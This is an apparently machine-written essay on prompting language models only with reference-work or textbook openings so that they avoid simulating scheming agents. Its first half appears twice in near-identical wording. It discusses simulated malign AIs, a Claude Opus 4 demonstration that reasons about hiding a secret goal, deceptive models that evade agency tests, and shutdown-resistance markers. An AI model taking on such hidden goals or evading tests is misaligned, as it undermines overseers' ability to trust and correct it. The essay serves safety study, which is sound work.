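# Restricting language-model prompts to textbooks, reference works and other non-agentic text

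## Language models as predictors, and the characters they simulate

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. With a suitable opening, a model will continue almost anything, including a sonnet, a court judgment or a quarrel between thieves. This worries some AI safety researchers, because a much more capable model could simulate a clever and hostile character well enough to be dangerous. One proposed safeguard is to let such a model continue only textbooks, encyclopedia entries and other descriptive writing.

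### Prediction and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which gives the probability of each possible next token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a document gives the probability of the whole document, so a model of next tokens also implicitly models which documents are likely to exist.

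The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over an enormous collection of books, web pages, code and conversation. At every position, an automatic procedure calculates a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if $p$ was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this many times. The penalty depends only on $p$, not on whether a sentence is true or what a reader might do after reading it.

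Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the term "base model" only for a model that has been through pre-training and no later training. They also explain that, although hardly anyone wants predictions of web text for their own sake, developers pre-train models because predicting a varied enough collection of text well requires a great deal of knowledge and some reasoning. If a document reads "What is 347 × 28?" and a worked solution follows, a model can predict the digits reliably only if something inside it carries out the multiplication. Similarly, predicting the moves in a chess game requires knowledge of the rules of chess.

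A program generates text from a language model by sampling. It picks one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each pick is random, the same opening can lead to many different continuations.

### The prompt as a condition

The user supplies the opening of a text, called the prompt, and the model predicts what would follow. In probability terms, the user is conditioning the model on the prompt. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe this as supposing that a certain sequence of tokens exists somewhere in the world and then looking at the worlds in which it does. They stress that a user can condition on a text but never directly on a fact. A prompt that begins with a title announcing a great discovery establishes only that a document with that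 title exists, and many documents with such titles contain no discovery.

They saw this when they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). The continuation explained that no single solution exists, which is what most articles with that heading would say. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, ARC being a research group. This changed the sort of document the model was continuing, and with it the sort of author. The new continuation stated that the report presented a full solution, though the passage they printed didn't contain one.

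Prompts rarely include a full description of who wrote them, so a model that can infer this from the text will predict better. Andreas tested whether a model does so using a made-up encyclopedia with three kinds of author: some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements by a single, unlabeled author. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. The articles it then generated contradicted one another, as the originals did, but individually 31 percent fitted an author of the first kind, 33 percent fitted the second, and the remaining 36 percent fitted only the author who believes everything. Halfway through an article, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started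 the network in the average state for articles by the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89 percent of the time.

Real authors do not write random lists of facts, as Andreas concedes, and such a simple toy experiment was likely to give a clear result. But Andreas also reviews an earlier, similar finding in ordinary prose, by Radford and colleagues, who trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, with 92 percent accuracy, and the researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by setting that unit high or low. So a model's predictions can depend on an estimate of the text's source, meaning the person, institution, AI or automatic process that produced it.

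### The predictor and what it predicts

Here are two invented prompts on the subject of lead. The first comes from a novel:

> "The auditors come on Friday," said Marta, "and half the bars in the vault are gilded lead. They will bring scales." Henrik shut the door before he answered.

The second opens an encyclopedia entry:

> Lead is a soft, dense metal with the chemical symbol Pb. It melts at

A good model will continue the first prompt with whatever Henrik would plausibly say. Lead is not much more than half as dense as gold, so weighing would expose the pair, and Henrik presumably knows it. His next line might propose a way to keep the auditors from weighing anything, or name an auditor who has debts. The model will continue the second prompt with a melting point of about 327 °C, and then perhaps the density and the main ores. The same network produces both continuations, using the same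 internal numbers and much the same chemistry. In the novel, though, Henrik is using the chemistry for a purpose. He is goal-directed, meaning that he chooses his words for the outcomes they bring about.

The network need not be like Henrik. It would just as readily write the lines of the auditor who catches him, and if the chapter ended there, it would go on to the next chapter without him. This is the simulator picture of language models, which *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) traces to the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, to Andreas, and to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In this picture, the model is the simulator and Henrik is a simulacrum, a simulated person or AI whose words or choices the model predicts. The model is often compared to the laws of physics, which govern everything a burglar does but don't share his goals. It can also simulate things that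 have no goals, such as a table of melting points.

The character need not be settled in advance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* compares a chatbot to someone who plays twenty questions without having chosen an object and just gives answers consistent with the earlier ones. Each answer rules out some of the objects that were still possible. Similarly, a half-written text is compatible with many characters, and sampling gradually narrows them down. Given the prompt above, Henrik might turn out to be a coward, a professional, or an undercover policeman.

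Hubinger and colleagues adopt janus's prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal, and with any level of skill up to a limit set by the predictor's own ability. They also assume that the models they hope to use make each prediction only to get the next piece of text right. Such a model would not write misleading sentences now to make later ones easier to guess, or try to seize computers to predict better. They add that it might still do these things if it were predicting an agent that would.

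### Why a simulated schemer matters

That exception is the source of the worry. If a model accurately predicts what a gifted swindler would write to a particular victim, the user gets a letter that would work on that victim, whether or not anything that produced it wanted the money. The same holds for a plan, computer code with a hidden flaw, or advice slanted to steer its reader. A person may act on the text, or a scaffold (software that feeds a model's output back to it or executes it through tools) may carry it out.

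Small versions of this already exist, and they are mostly harmless. Marks and colleagues print a story by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, in which a man's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job. He has been quietly pursuing the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and what she does not know. In another case, they began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an assistant, with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with making paperclips, the AI's goal in a well-known takeover story, and reasoned that no one would detect the goal as long as it avoided the subject. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training had given the assistant any such aim. The opening words implied an AI with a secret goal, and the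 model completed them with a stock example from its training data.

The paperclip demonstration was harmless, but a model could do harm if it were capable enough to write a hostile character's strategy as well as that character could devise it. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about a model imitating a malign AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people reading its output. They point out that you probably shouldn't trust a human who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence. For the same reason, you shouldn't trust a model with only human-level ability that was doing so.

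Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives a reason to think that a model trained on human writing could produce schemers more capable than humans. The internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The person who made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that predicts the list has to factor each number, which is far harder. Likewise, a person may spend a week on a paragraph that the model must predict token by token, with a fixed amount of computation for each token. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text.

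I find it hard to see a way round that as a point about incentives, but it is only about incentives.

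## Language models as predictors, and the characters they simulate

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Given a suitable opening, a model will continue almost any kind of text, including a sonnet, a court judgment or a quarrel between thieves. This range worries some AI safety researchers because a much more capable model could simulate a clever, hostile character dangerously well. One proposed safeguard is to let such a model continue only textbooks, encyclopedia entries and other descriptive writing.

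### Prediction and sampling

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})$, which gives the probability of each possible next token $x_i$ given all the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities for every token in a document gives the probability of the whole document, so a model of next tokens is implicitly a model of which documents are likely to exist.

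The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversation, and at every position an automatic procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller. The penalty depends only on $p$, not on whether the text is true or what a reader might do after reading it.

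Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use the term "base model" only for a model that has been pre-trained and not trained further. They also explain why developers train models to predict web text when hardly anyone wants the predictions themselves. Predicting a varied enough collection of text well requires a great deal of knowledge and some reasoning. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" followed by a worked solution, a model can predict the digits reliably only if it performs the multiplication internally. Predicting the moves in a chess game requires knowledge of the rules.

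To generate text by sampling, a program picks one token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because each token is picked at random, the same opening can lead to many different continuations.

### The prompt as a condition

The prompt is the opening text that a user supplies. In probability terms, the user conditions the model by fixing part of a text and sampling what the model predicts would follow. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes this as supposing that a certain sequence of tokens exists somewhere in the world and then looking at the worlds in which it does. The paper stresses that a user can condition only on text, never directly on a fact. If a prompt begins with a title announcing a great discovery, the model predicts the text of a document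 with that title, and many such documents contain no discovery.

They ran into this themselves when they gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). The model continued with a few paragraphs saying that no single solution exists, as most articles with that heading would. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading (ARC is a research group). This changed the kind of document the model was continuing, and so the kind of author it simulated. The model now wrote the introduction to a report that claims to present a full solution, though the passage they printed didn't include the solution itself.

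Prompts rarely include a full description of their author, so a model that can infer the author from the text will predict better. Andreas built a small example to test whether a model does this. It uses an encyclopedia with three kinds of author: some believe one set of statements, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author, with no label to show which kind. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. The articles it then generated contradicted one another, as the originals did. Of these, 31 percent fitted an author of the first kind, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent fitted only the author who believes everything. Halfway through an article, a simple statistical readout of the network's internal state identified the kind of author with 98 percent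 accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state for articles by the first kind of author, it produced that author's statements 89 percent of the time.

Andreas concedes that real authors do not write random lists of facts, and such a simplified experiment was likely to give a clear result. But a similar result had already appeared with ordinary prose. Andreas reviews work by Radford and colleagues, who trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. One unit in the network indicated with 92 percent accuracy whether the reviewer was pleased, and the researchers could make the model write praise or complaints by forcing that unit high or low. So a model's predictions can depend on an estimate of the text's source, which may be a person, an institution, an AI or an automatic process.

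### The predictor and what it predicts

Here are two invented prompts on the subject of lead. The first comes from a novel:

> "The auditors come on Friday," said Marta, "and half the bars in the vault are gilded lead. They will bring scales." Henrik shut the door before he answered.

The second opens an encyclopedia entry:

> Lead is a soft, dense metal with the chemical symbol Pb. It melts at

A good model will continue the first prompt with whatever Henrik would plausibly say. Lead is only a little more than half as dense as gold, so weighing the metal would expose the pair, and Henrik presumably knows this. He might next suggest a way to keep the auditors from weighing anything, or name an auditor who has debts. The model will continue the second prompt with lead's melting point, about 327 °C, and then perhaps its density and main ores. The same network produces both continuations, using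 the same internal numbers and much the same chemistry. In the novel, though, the chemistry serves Henrik's purpose. He is goal-directed, meaning that he chooses his words for the outcomes they bring about.

The network that predicts Henrik's words doesn't necessarily share his goals. It would just as readily write the lines of the auditor who catches him, and if the chapter ended there, it would go on to the next one without him. This is the simulator picture of language models, which *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) traces to the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, to Andreas, and to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In this picture, the model is the simulator and Henrik is a simulacrum, a person or AI whose words or choices the model predicts. A model can also simulate a table of melting points, which has no goals. The model is often compared to the laws of physics,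 which govern everything a burglar does but don't have his goals.

The character doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* compares a chatbot to someone who plays twenty questions without having chosen an object. Each answer has to be consistent with the earlier ones, and it rules out some of the remaining objects. Similarly, a half-written text is compatible with many characters. Henrik might turn out to be a coward, a professional, or an undercover policeman, and sampling narrows down the possibilities as the text continues.

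Hubinger and colleagues adopt janus's prediction orthogonality thesis that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to a limit set by its own ability. They also assume that the models they hope to use would optimize each prediction only for accuracy on the next piece of text. A model like that would not write misleading sentences now to make later ones easier to guess, or try to seize computers in order to predict better. They add that it might still behave in these ways if it were predicting an agent that would.

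### Why a simulated schemer matters

The worry comes from that exception. If a model accurately predicts what a gifted swindler would write to a particular victim, the user has a letter that would work on that victim, whether or not anything that produced it wanted the money. The same is true of a plan, code with a hidden flaw, or advice slanted to steer its reader. A person may act on the text, or a scaffold may, which is software that feeds a model's output back to it or carries it out through tools.

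Small versions of this already exist, and they are mostly harmless. Marks and colleagues include a story written by the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a man's former colleague asks him to recommend her for a job. He has been quietly pursuing the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to keep track of what each character wants and what she does not know. In another case, they began the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an assistant, with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". These words fit an AI with a secret goal, and the model supplied a stock one from its training data, making paperclips, which comes from a well-known AI-takeover story. It then reasoned about how to keep the goal hidden. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training had given the assistant any such goal.

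Paperclips in a demonstration are harmless, but a model could do harm if it were capable enough to write a hostile character's strategy as well as that character could devise it. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about models simulating a malign AI, one whose goals conflict with those of the people reading its output. They point out that you probably shouldn't trust a human who was doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence. The same applies to a model with only human-level ability.

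A model trained on human writing might simulate schemers more capable than the people who wrote it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that the training task keeps rewarding improvement past those people's ability. For example, the internet probably contains a list of numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting it has to factor each number, which is far harder. Similarly, a person may take days to write a passage that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation for each token.

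This seems right as a point about incentives. But it doesn't follow that any given model reaches the level of ability that training rewards (Yudkowsky grants that the models of the time would not factor large numbers), or that a simulated character has all of the model's ability. In Yudkowsky's own example, an actress plays an error-prone person by working out which errors that person would make, and she can be much cleverer than the character. A model's ability limits how capable its characters can be, and the prompt strongly affects how close they come to that limit.

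### Disputes over the simulator picture

Whether real networks work this way is an open question. Hubinger and colleagues favour a similar view, in which the network is a predictive model of the whole world rather than of one author at a time, but they list many alternatives. A pre-trained network might instead be a loose collection of rules of thumb, an agent that minimises its prediction error, or a deceptive agent that seeks power. Yudkowsky denies that the models are simulators, arguing that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one. A commenter on his essay objected that the training task is prediction, but that this does not settle what training produces. The objection is fair, and it also applies to careless versions of the simulator picture. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar complaint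 about people who dismiss models as mere next-token predictors. It argues that, at the level where that description fits an AI, a human brain is a predictor of its next sense datum.

The dispute matters to any safeguard that works through the prompt. If only the simulated characters have goals, a prompt that evokes no scheming character is enough to prevent scheming. But if the network has goals of its own, they are present even when the text is about something like melting points.

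### Post-training

Prompting alone can turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work in which the prompt contained fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant, so the most likely continuation of a fifteenth was also helpful. Developers now go beyond prompting and change the model itself, a process called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on selected conversations, reinforcement learning from human ratings (which makes highly rated answers more probable), and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Post-training produces the assistant persona, the character that the model presents as itself. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the hypothesis that post-training assembles this character from fragments of the many speakers in the training data, and that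 the character therefore inherits whatever values those fragments carry.

Nearly all models in use in 2026 have had post-training, so arguments about base models apply to them only in part. Some base-model behaviour does survive post-training. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model treated it as a line in a programmer's notebook file and, much as a base model might, continued the file instead of writing a poem.

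Another of their tests gave a different result. They wrote a passage in which a person flips a coin to choose between two tasks for the model, an easy sum about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the result that led to the dice 88 percent of the time, and with the other 1 percent of the time. The preference held across fifty variants of the passage, while the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave the two results about even odds. These are one company's tests of its own models, but they are some evidence against expecting pure prediction outside a conversation, because the assistant's preferences influenced the coin flip even though the assistant was not speaking in the passage. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* also reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when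 they are generating text of their own.

Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that many post-trained models are still predictors, with post-training acting as one more condition on the text. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view goes beyond the evidence. They offer several readings of the coin result. The network may have taken on the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict situations that go the way the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes. They do not claim to know which reading is correct, and they do not yet have a good way to measure how much post-training adds that the base model lacked.

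## The proposal and which texts count as non-agentic

The people who suggested restricting prompts had base models in mind and mostly made the suggestion in comment threads. The clearest early case is a comment from late 2021 on a dialogue in which Ngo and Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers, argue about how hard alignment is.

### The 2067 textbook

One commenter wrote that they had yet to read a convincing case that GPT-6, then only a name for a model well beyond anything in use, would mean certain doom. They could see the danger in a prompt like "this is the output of a superintelligence optimising for human happiness:". But they thought the prompt "Advanced AI Alignment, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, release date: March 2067, Chapter 1:" would probably produce the model's estimate of a future AI safety textbook. They thought such a book would be enormously valuable and probably wouldn't contain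 anything that could destroy the world directly, since the model would be writing what it predicted Yudkowsky would put in the book, not code.

Another commenter replied that the hard part was proving that no unsafe prompts exist, not showing that safe ones do, and that a model able to write those chapters might already be dangerous. The first commenter agreed that the model would have unsafe prompts and that releasing it publicly would be a disaster. They had in mind a small, careful team working with the model in a closed room, with no internet connection and very strict rules. The reply was that nothing would keep the model inside that room, because someone who didn't care about the safety of their prompts could rebuild it before the team's insights had helped the rest of the world, and that governments were probably no more than a year behind.

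The demand for proof seems too strong as an objection to the restriction itself. A team that uses only textbook prompts doesn't have to show that every other prompt is safe. The point about other teams is harder to answer, because the restriction only constrains teams that follow it.

In a further reply, a commenter questioned whether the prompt would produce the book at all. The commenter had tried it on GPT-J, a much smaller model, and got an index with some chapter names. A better model might continue with the rest of the comment thread, an article about the book, a joke version, or the real book with subtle mistakes in it. It might also produce what an AI would write, if it predicted that an AI would have taken over by 2067. The commenter's deeper objection was that the network would have to model a future Yudkowsky in great detail to predict the book well, and training might first find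 a simpler, general procedure that pursues some goal and happens to give the right predictions.

The first commenter thought most of these problems could be fixed. Developers could add provenance tags (labels stating where a text came from) to the training data, the team could sample the book many times, and safety researchers could check the results. The commenter claimed only that the world would not obviously end if someone tried this, not that it would be safe at extreme levels of capability.

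### Where else the idea appears

No paper appears to propose the restriction as a method in its own right or to test it. The proposal is pieced together from remarks like these and from work with broader aims.

The most similar idea is Hubinger and colleagues' basic proposal, which is to predict the most useful things that humans would write and avoid predicting AIs. That rule would allow a prompt in which a human general explains his plan of attack. A restriction to reference works would exclude the general as well as AIs. In *Training Goals for Large Language Models*, Treutlein (2022) treats a system that models text as a kind of oracle AI, which only answers questions, but sets aside which prompts to use. The restriction would be one way to choose them.

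Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) considers how one might get a model to predict a researcher at work over a very long time. A commenter asked what the elaborate scenario was for. If it only primed the model to write an alignment textbook, they didn't see how it was safer than asking directly for the textbook, with proofs.

Some experiments are relevant to this question but don't answer it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest altering an excerpt from a textbook on electromagnetism so that space has seven dimensions, then seeing whether a model continues with science fiction, the original textbook, or correct physics for seven dimensions. This would show how strongly the textbook form controls the continuation, but not whether it keeps agents out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the training documents but not the genre of the prompt. On one set of questions, base models chose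 the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. This rose to 51 percent with extra training documents about misbehaving AI and fell to 9 percent with extra documents about well-behaved AI. The improvement carried over to a second set of questions, drawn from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Those questions were still about what an AI should do, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would continue a prompt on the melting point of lead.

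### The argument for the restriction

Set out in steps, the case runs as follows.

1. A base model continues a prompt with the text it predicts would follow, and it has no goals of its own.
2. So it writes out a dangerous strategy only when it is predicting someone who has one.
3. A model can predict a text with no visible agent without modelling any agent.
4. After an opening that reads like a reference work, the likeliest continuation is more of the same work, again with no visible agent.
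5. Therefore a user who gives the model only such openings will not get a dangerous agent's strategy.

Premise 1 is the disputed simulator picture, and without it the argument doesn't get started.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a 2022 post, gives the clearest reasoning for premise 2. A generative model ranks possible continuations by how likely they are, not by how well they would achieve a goal. If a user conditions the model on somebody getting a lot of paperclips, it describes a person buying them at a shop rather than a machine turning the planet into paperclips, because the purchase is much more likely. The post raises more concern about the characters a model might simulate, since some could behave well until they detected that their words were reaching the real world. A prompt could try to exclude such characters, for example by describing the speaker as highly sceptical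 that the world is a simulation, but each added condition may make the predicted world less like the ordinary one.

A plain reference prompt has an advantage here because encyclopedia entries on lead are common and have an ordinary explanation, whereas a textbook from 2067 that solves alignment would need an unusual one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that, in general, asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which increases the risk of simulating a manipulative superintelligence.

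The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is ambiguous. It moves from "no visible agent", which describes the page, to "without modelling any agent", which describes what happens inside the network. That step is easy to justify for the speed of light, 299,792,458 metres per second, because those digits appear thousands of times in the training data and a model can reproduce them without modelling who typed them. It is much harder to justify for the 2067 textbook, which would contain results that nobody has found yet. The model can't copy them, so it has to work out what a future researcher would discover, choose to include and argue. Hubinger and colleagues expect capable models to do something like this for human writing in general. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a good predictor would simulate the writers and their immediate environment in more detail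 than distant parts of the world.

In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky argues that if it is hard to get trustworthy work out of a "machine actress" playing someone of his ability who thinks for a thousand years, then a plan to have AIs do the alignment research fails at its first step. A textbook's sober prose would not help with that, because the thinking has to happen before the prose is written.

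So premise 3 is least believable for the most valuable texts, whose contents people don't already know. A defender could adopt a weaker premise, that the model does simulate an author but a harmless one. That may well be true of most chemistry entries, but the method's safety would then depend on who the author is, which premise 3 was supposed to make irrelevant.

### Four tests for non-agentic text

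Roughly, non-agentic text describes or explains, and no speaker in it appears to pursue an outcome in the world. Bereska and Gavves (2023) illustrate the contrast with two prompts in *Taming Simulators*. A request to describe a tranquil forest with a stream produces a description of sunlight, a lush canopy and mossy ground, which they call a non-agentic simulacrum. A request for a persuasive speech on recycling produces a speaker who addresses "Ladies and gentlemen" and calls on them to preserve the planet. They call this an agentic simulacrum because it mimics a human speaker's goal-directed language.

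These two texts show that there is a difference, but they vary in several ways at once, including purpose (description or exhortation) and audience (none or a hall full of people). Separating four tests helps to decide harder cases.

- Subject matter: is the text about things that have no goals, such as metals or orbits?
- Form: does it consist of statements, definitions and tables, with no story, dialogue or instructions?
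- Stance: does the speaker refrain from urging, pleading, bargaining or telling the reader what to do?
- Purpose: did someone write it so that people would know or understand something, with no further end in view?

The results for six kinds of text are below. "Mixed" means that the answer varies between examples or within one.

| Text | Subject matter | Form | Stance | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
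| Table of physical constants | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Encyclopedia entry on lead | pass at first | pass | pass | pass |
| Biography | fail | mixed | mixed | mixed |
| History of a war | fail | mixed | pass, usually | mixed |
| Repair manual for a pump | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Chemistry textbook with exercises | pass | mixed | mixed | pass |

Only the table of constants is completely non-agentic. The entry on lead starts out that way, but a full-length entry will probably go on to cover Roman water pipes and then the companies that sold leaded petrol, and companies have aims. A prompt that passes every test can therefore lead naturally to a text that fails one.

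The war history and the repair manual get almost exactly opposite results. The manual fails three tests because it is full of commands. The writer of "Close the valve before you loosen the housing" is clearly trying to bring something about, in this case a working pump. The historian may never give the reader an order. But to explain why a general crossed a river at night, the historian has to reconstruct what he wanted and what he expected the enemy to do. A model predicting the next paragraph has to do much the same. If the worry is that a model will simulate strategists, the subject-matter test ranks these two texts correctly, and the form and stance tests rank them in the wrong order.

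Biographies raise the same problem on a smaller scale, and their purposes vary more. A scholar may want to record the facts of a life and an authorised biographer may want to rescue a reputation, but both can write very similar sentences about the subject's schooldays.

Textbook exercises leave a different kind of gap. "Calculate the mass of lead in 50 grams of lead oxide" is harmless, although it is phrased as a command. But a marketing textbook could just as properly include the exercise "Draft a letter that would persuade a hesitant customer to sign". A model that supplies the worked answer writes a persuasive letter while still producing textbook text. Almost any request can be phrased as an exercise, so the restriction achieves very little if it admits textbooks with exercises without checking what those exercises require.

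Purpose matters most for safety and is the hardest to check. The forest description from Bereska and Gavves passes the first three tests, but the same words in a holiday company's brochure would fail the fourth, the purpose test. A prompt contains only the words, so nobody can enforce that test by reading prompts. Reading prompts is enough to enforce the form and stance tests, and also the subject-matter test if history, biography and most of economics are excluded.

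Form and stance may be measurable. In the 1980s the linguist Douglas Biber counted dozens of grammatical features in a large collection of English texts and looked for those that tend to occur together. One group, which includes past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, is typical of narrative. Another, which includes conditional clauses and words such as "must", "should" and "will", is typical of open persuasion. A program could score a prompt on both groups and reject anything above a threshold. But the scores would depend on wording alone, so the holiday brochure would pass.

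Hubinger and colleagues offer a different sort of test, for models rather than texts, in an appendix on markers of agentic behaviour. The tester asks the model what it would do if humans wanted to shut it down, whether it wants money or a robot to control, and what goal it would give to another AI it was building. The tester also asks whether it would give up something it cares about now to get more of it later. These questions should be put to a model that has had no training on them beyond pre-training.

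They point out that a pure predictor would also show more of these markers when its prompt led it to predict an agent. This makes it harder to find out whether post-training turns predictors into agents, which is their aim, and they suggest comparing the model's answers with those of humans. The same effect could be used to test the restriction. If reference-work prompts do what their supporters hope, a model should show fewer markers after an encyclopedia opening than after the opening of a conversation. The test is hard to run because a question about shutdown in the middle of an entry on lead turns the entry into an interview, which the model then continues. And as Hubinger and colleagues warn, a deceptive model could give whatever answers avoid suspicion, so a low score would not show that it was safe.

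### Restricting the prompt and checking the output

Even a well-chosen prompt will sometimes lead to agentic text, because sampling is random. An encyclopedia entry may quote an activist at length, or it may end and be followed by a forum thread about it. A user who wants non-agentic output must therefore also check what the model writes. They could apply the tests used for prompts to each paragraph and stop sampling as soon as a speaker begins to urge or bargain.

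The commenter with the 2067 textbook wanted a stronger check, in which safety researchers judge whether the book is correct. The commenter argued that verifying an interesting solution is easier than producing one. This is plausible for a proof that a computer can check, but much less obvious for a chapter that argues about how future AI systems will behave. A misleading chapter would also mislead the researchers checking it.

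Repeated sampling adds another problem. If the team draws a hundred versions and keeps the one its reviewers find most convincing, it selects for text that convinces reviewers, even though no version was written with that aim. Another commenter in the same thread saw a similar danger in adding to the prompt reviews that praise the book's accuracy. The prompt would then resemble the input of a decision transformer, a model that receives a target score and predicts the actions that go with it. A plain prompt and a single sample avoid both problems but produce a worse book.

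### Harm with no agent in the text

The restriction is meant to prevent the model from writing on behalf of a character with bad intentions, but text can do damage without any such character. In 2020, someone asked on an alignment forum what could go wrong if a future GPT wrote a post there about how to inspect machine learning models. One participant answered by imagining a harmful post on each of the forum's usual topics. A post on the theory of fun describes a card game so enjoyable that everyone stops working on AI safety. A post about AIs that stimulate their own reward describes a form of meditation so easy and pleasant that people do nothing else. A post on extreme future suffering traumatises everyone who reads it. Another gives a compelling but false argument that safe AI is impossible.

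Some of these are jokes, but the pattern is serious. A card game has no goals, and a description of its rules would pass the tests of subject matter and purpose, and perhaps the other two. The same list includes a post in which the model starts simulating an agent halfway through, which is a different kind of failure. The participant's remedy for the false argument was to have the model write a counterargument and see whether the original held up. Another participant worried that small errors could gradually build up through feedback if researchers chose their next projects by reading the model's text, because text that is likely to come next is not always right.

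Hubinger and colleagues warn that states or terrorists could deliberately misuse predictive models to obtain weapon designs. A weapon design can be as non-agentic as a table of constants, and the danger comes from what the reader intends to do with it.

Yudkowsky's objection goes further than any of these cases. It appears in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), a log of his discussion with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Ngo had suggested that AI systems might do alignment research, or state plans without carrying them out, leaving the rest to people. Yudkowsky answered that systems which do alignment research better than people are dangerous because of the "lethally powerful work they are doing", however they do it. He saw no significant improvement in having people carry out the plans if the plans were powerful enough to save the world. Shah had summarised him as saying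 that a plan can be dangerous even when no agent wanted its goal. Yudkowsky found that wording confused and said he would rather avoid the word "agent".

If he is right, the genre of the 2067 textbook makes little difference, because any book good enough to matter comes from a process that is already dangerous. Shah thought the danger begins later. He argued that a stated plan could cause extinction only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it was leading, and he thought there was a fair chance that systems would reach the level of ability people needed before they could produce such a plan. His reply is more convincing for a textbook than for a plan. Readers can test a textbook's claims on small systems, a chapter at a time, and discard the parts that fail, but they may have to carry out most of a plan before they find out what it does.

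## How a reference-work prompt changes what a model predicts

The case for the restriction relies on the claim that when a prompt reads like the opening of a reference work, the most likely continuation is more of the same work. This is usually true. Probability theory explains why, and also how a text that begins as an encyclopedia entry can turn into something else.

### Weighing the possible sources

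The sentence "Lead is a soft, dense metal with the chemical symbol Pb" could open an encyclopedia entry, a child's homework, a scrap dealer's web page or a forum comment. An ideal predictor would use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each source is. It would weight each source by how common it is, multiply that weight by the probability that the source would open with this sentence, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. If there are fifty forum comments for every encyclopedia entry, but an encyclopedia entry is 10,000 times more likely to begin this way, the odds favour an encyclopedia entry over a forum comment by 200 to 1.

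The prediction is an average of what all the sources would write next, using the new weights:

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{sources}} p(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt}) \times p(\text{text} \mid \text{source}, \text{prompt})$$

Here $p(\text{source} \mid \text{prompt})$ is the weight of a source given the prompt, and $p(\text{text} \mid \text{source}, \text{prompt})$ is the probability that this source, having written the prompt, would continue with the text. Statisticians call such an average a mixture.

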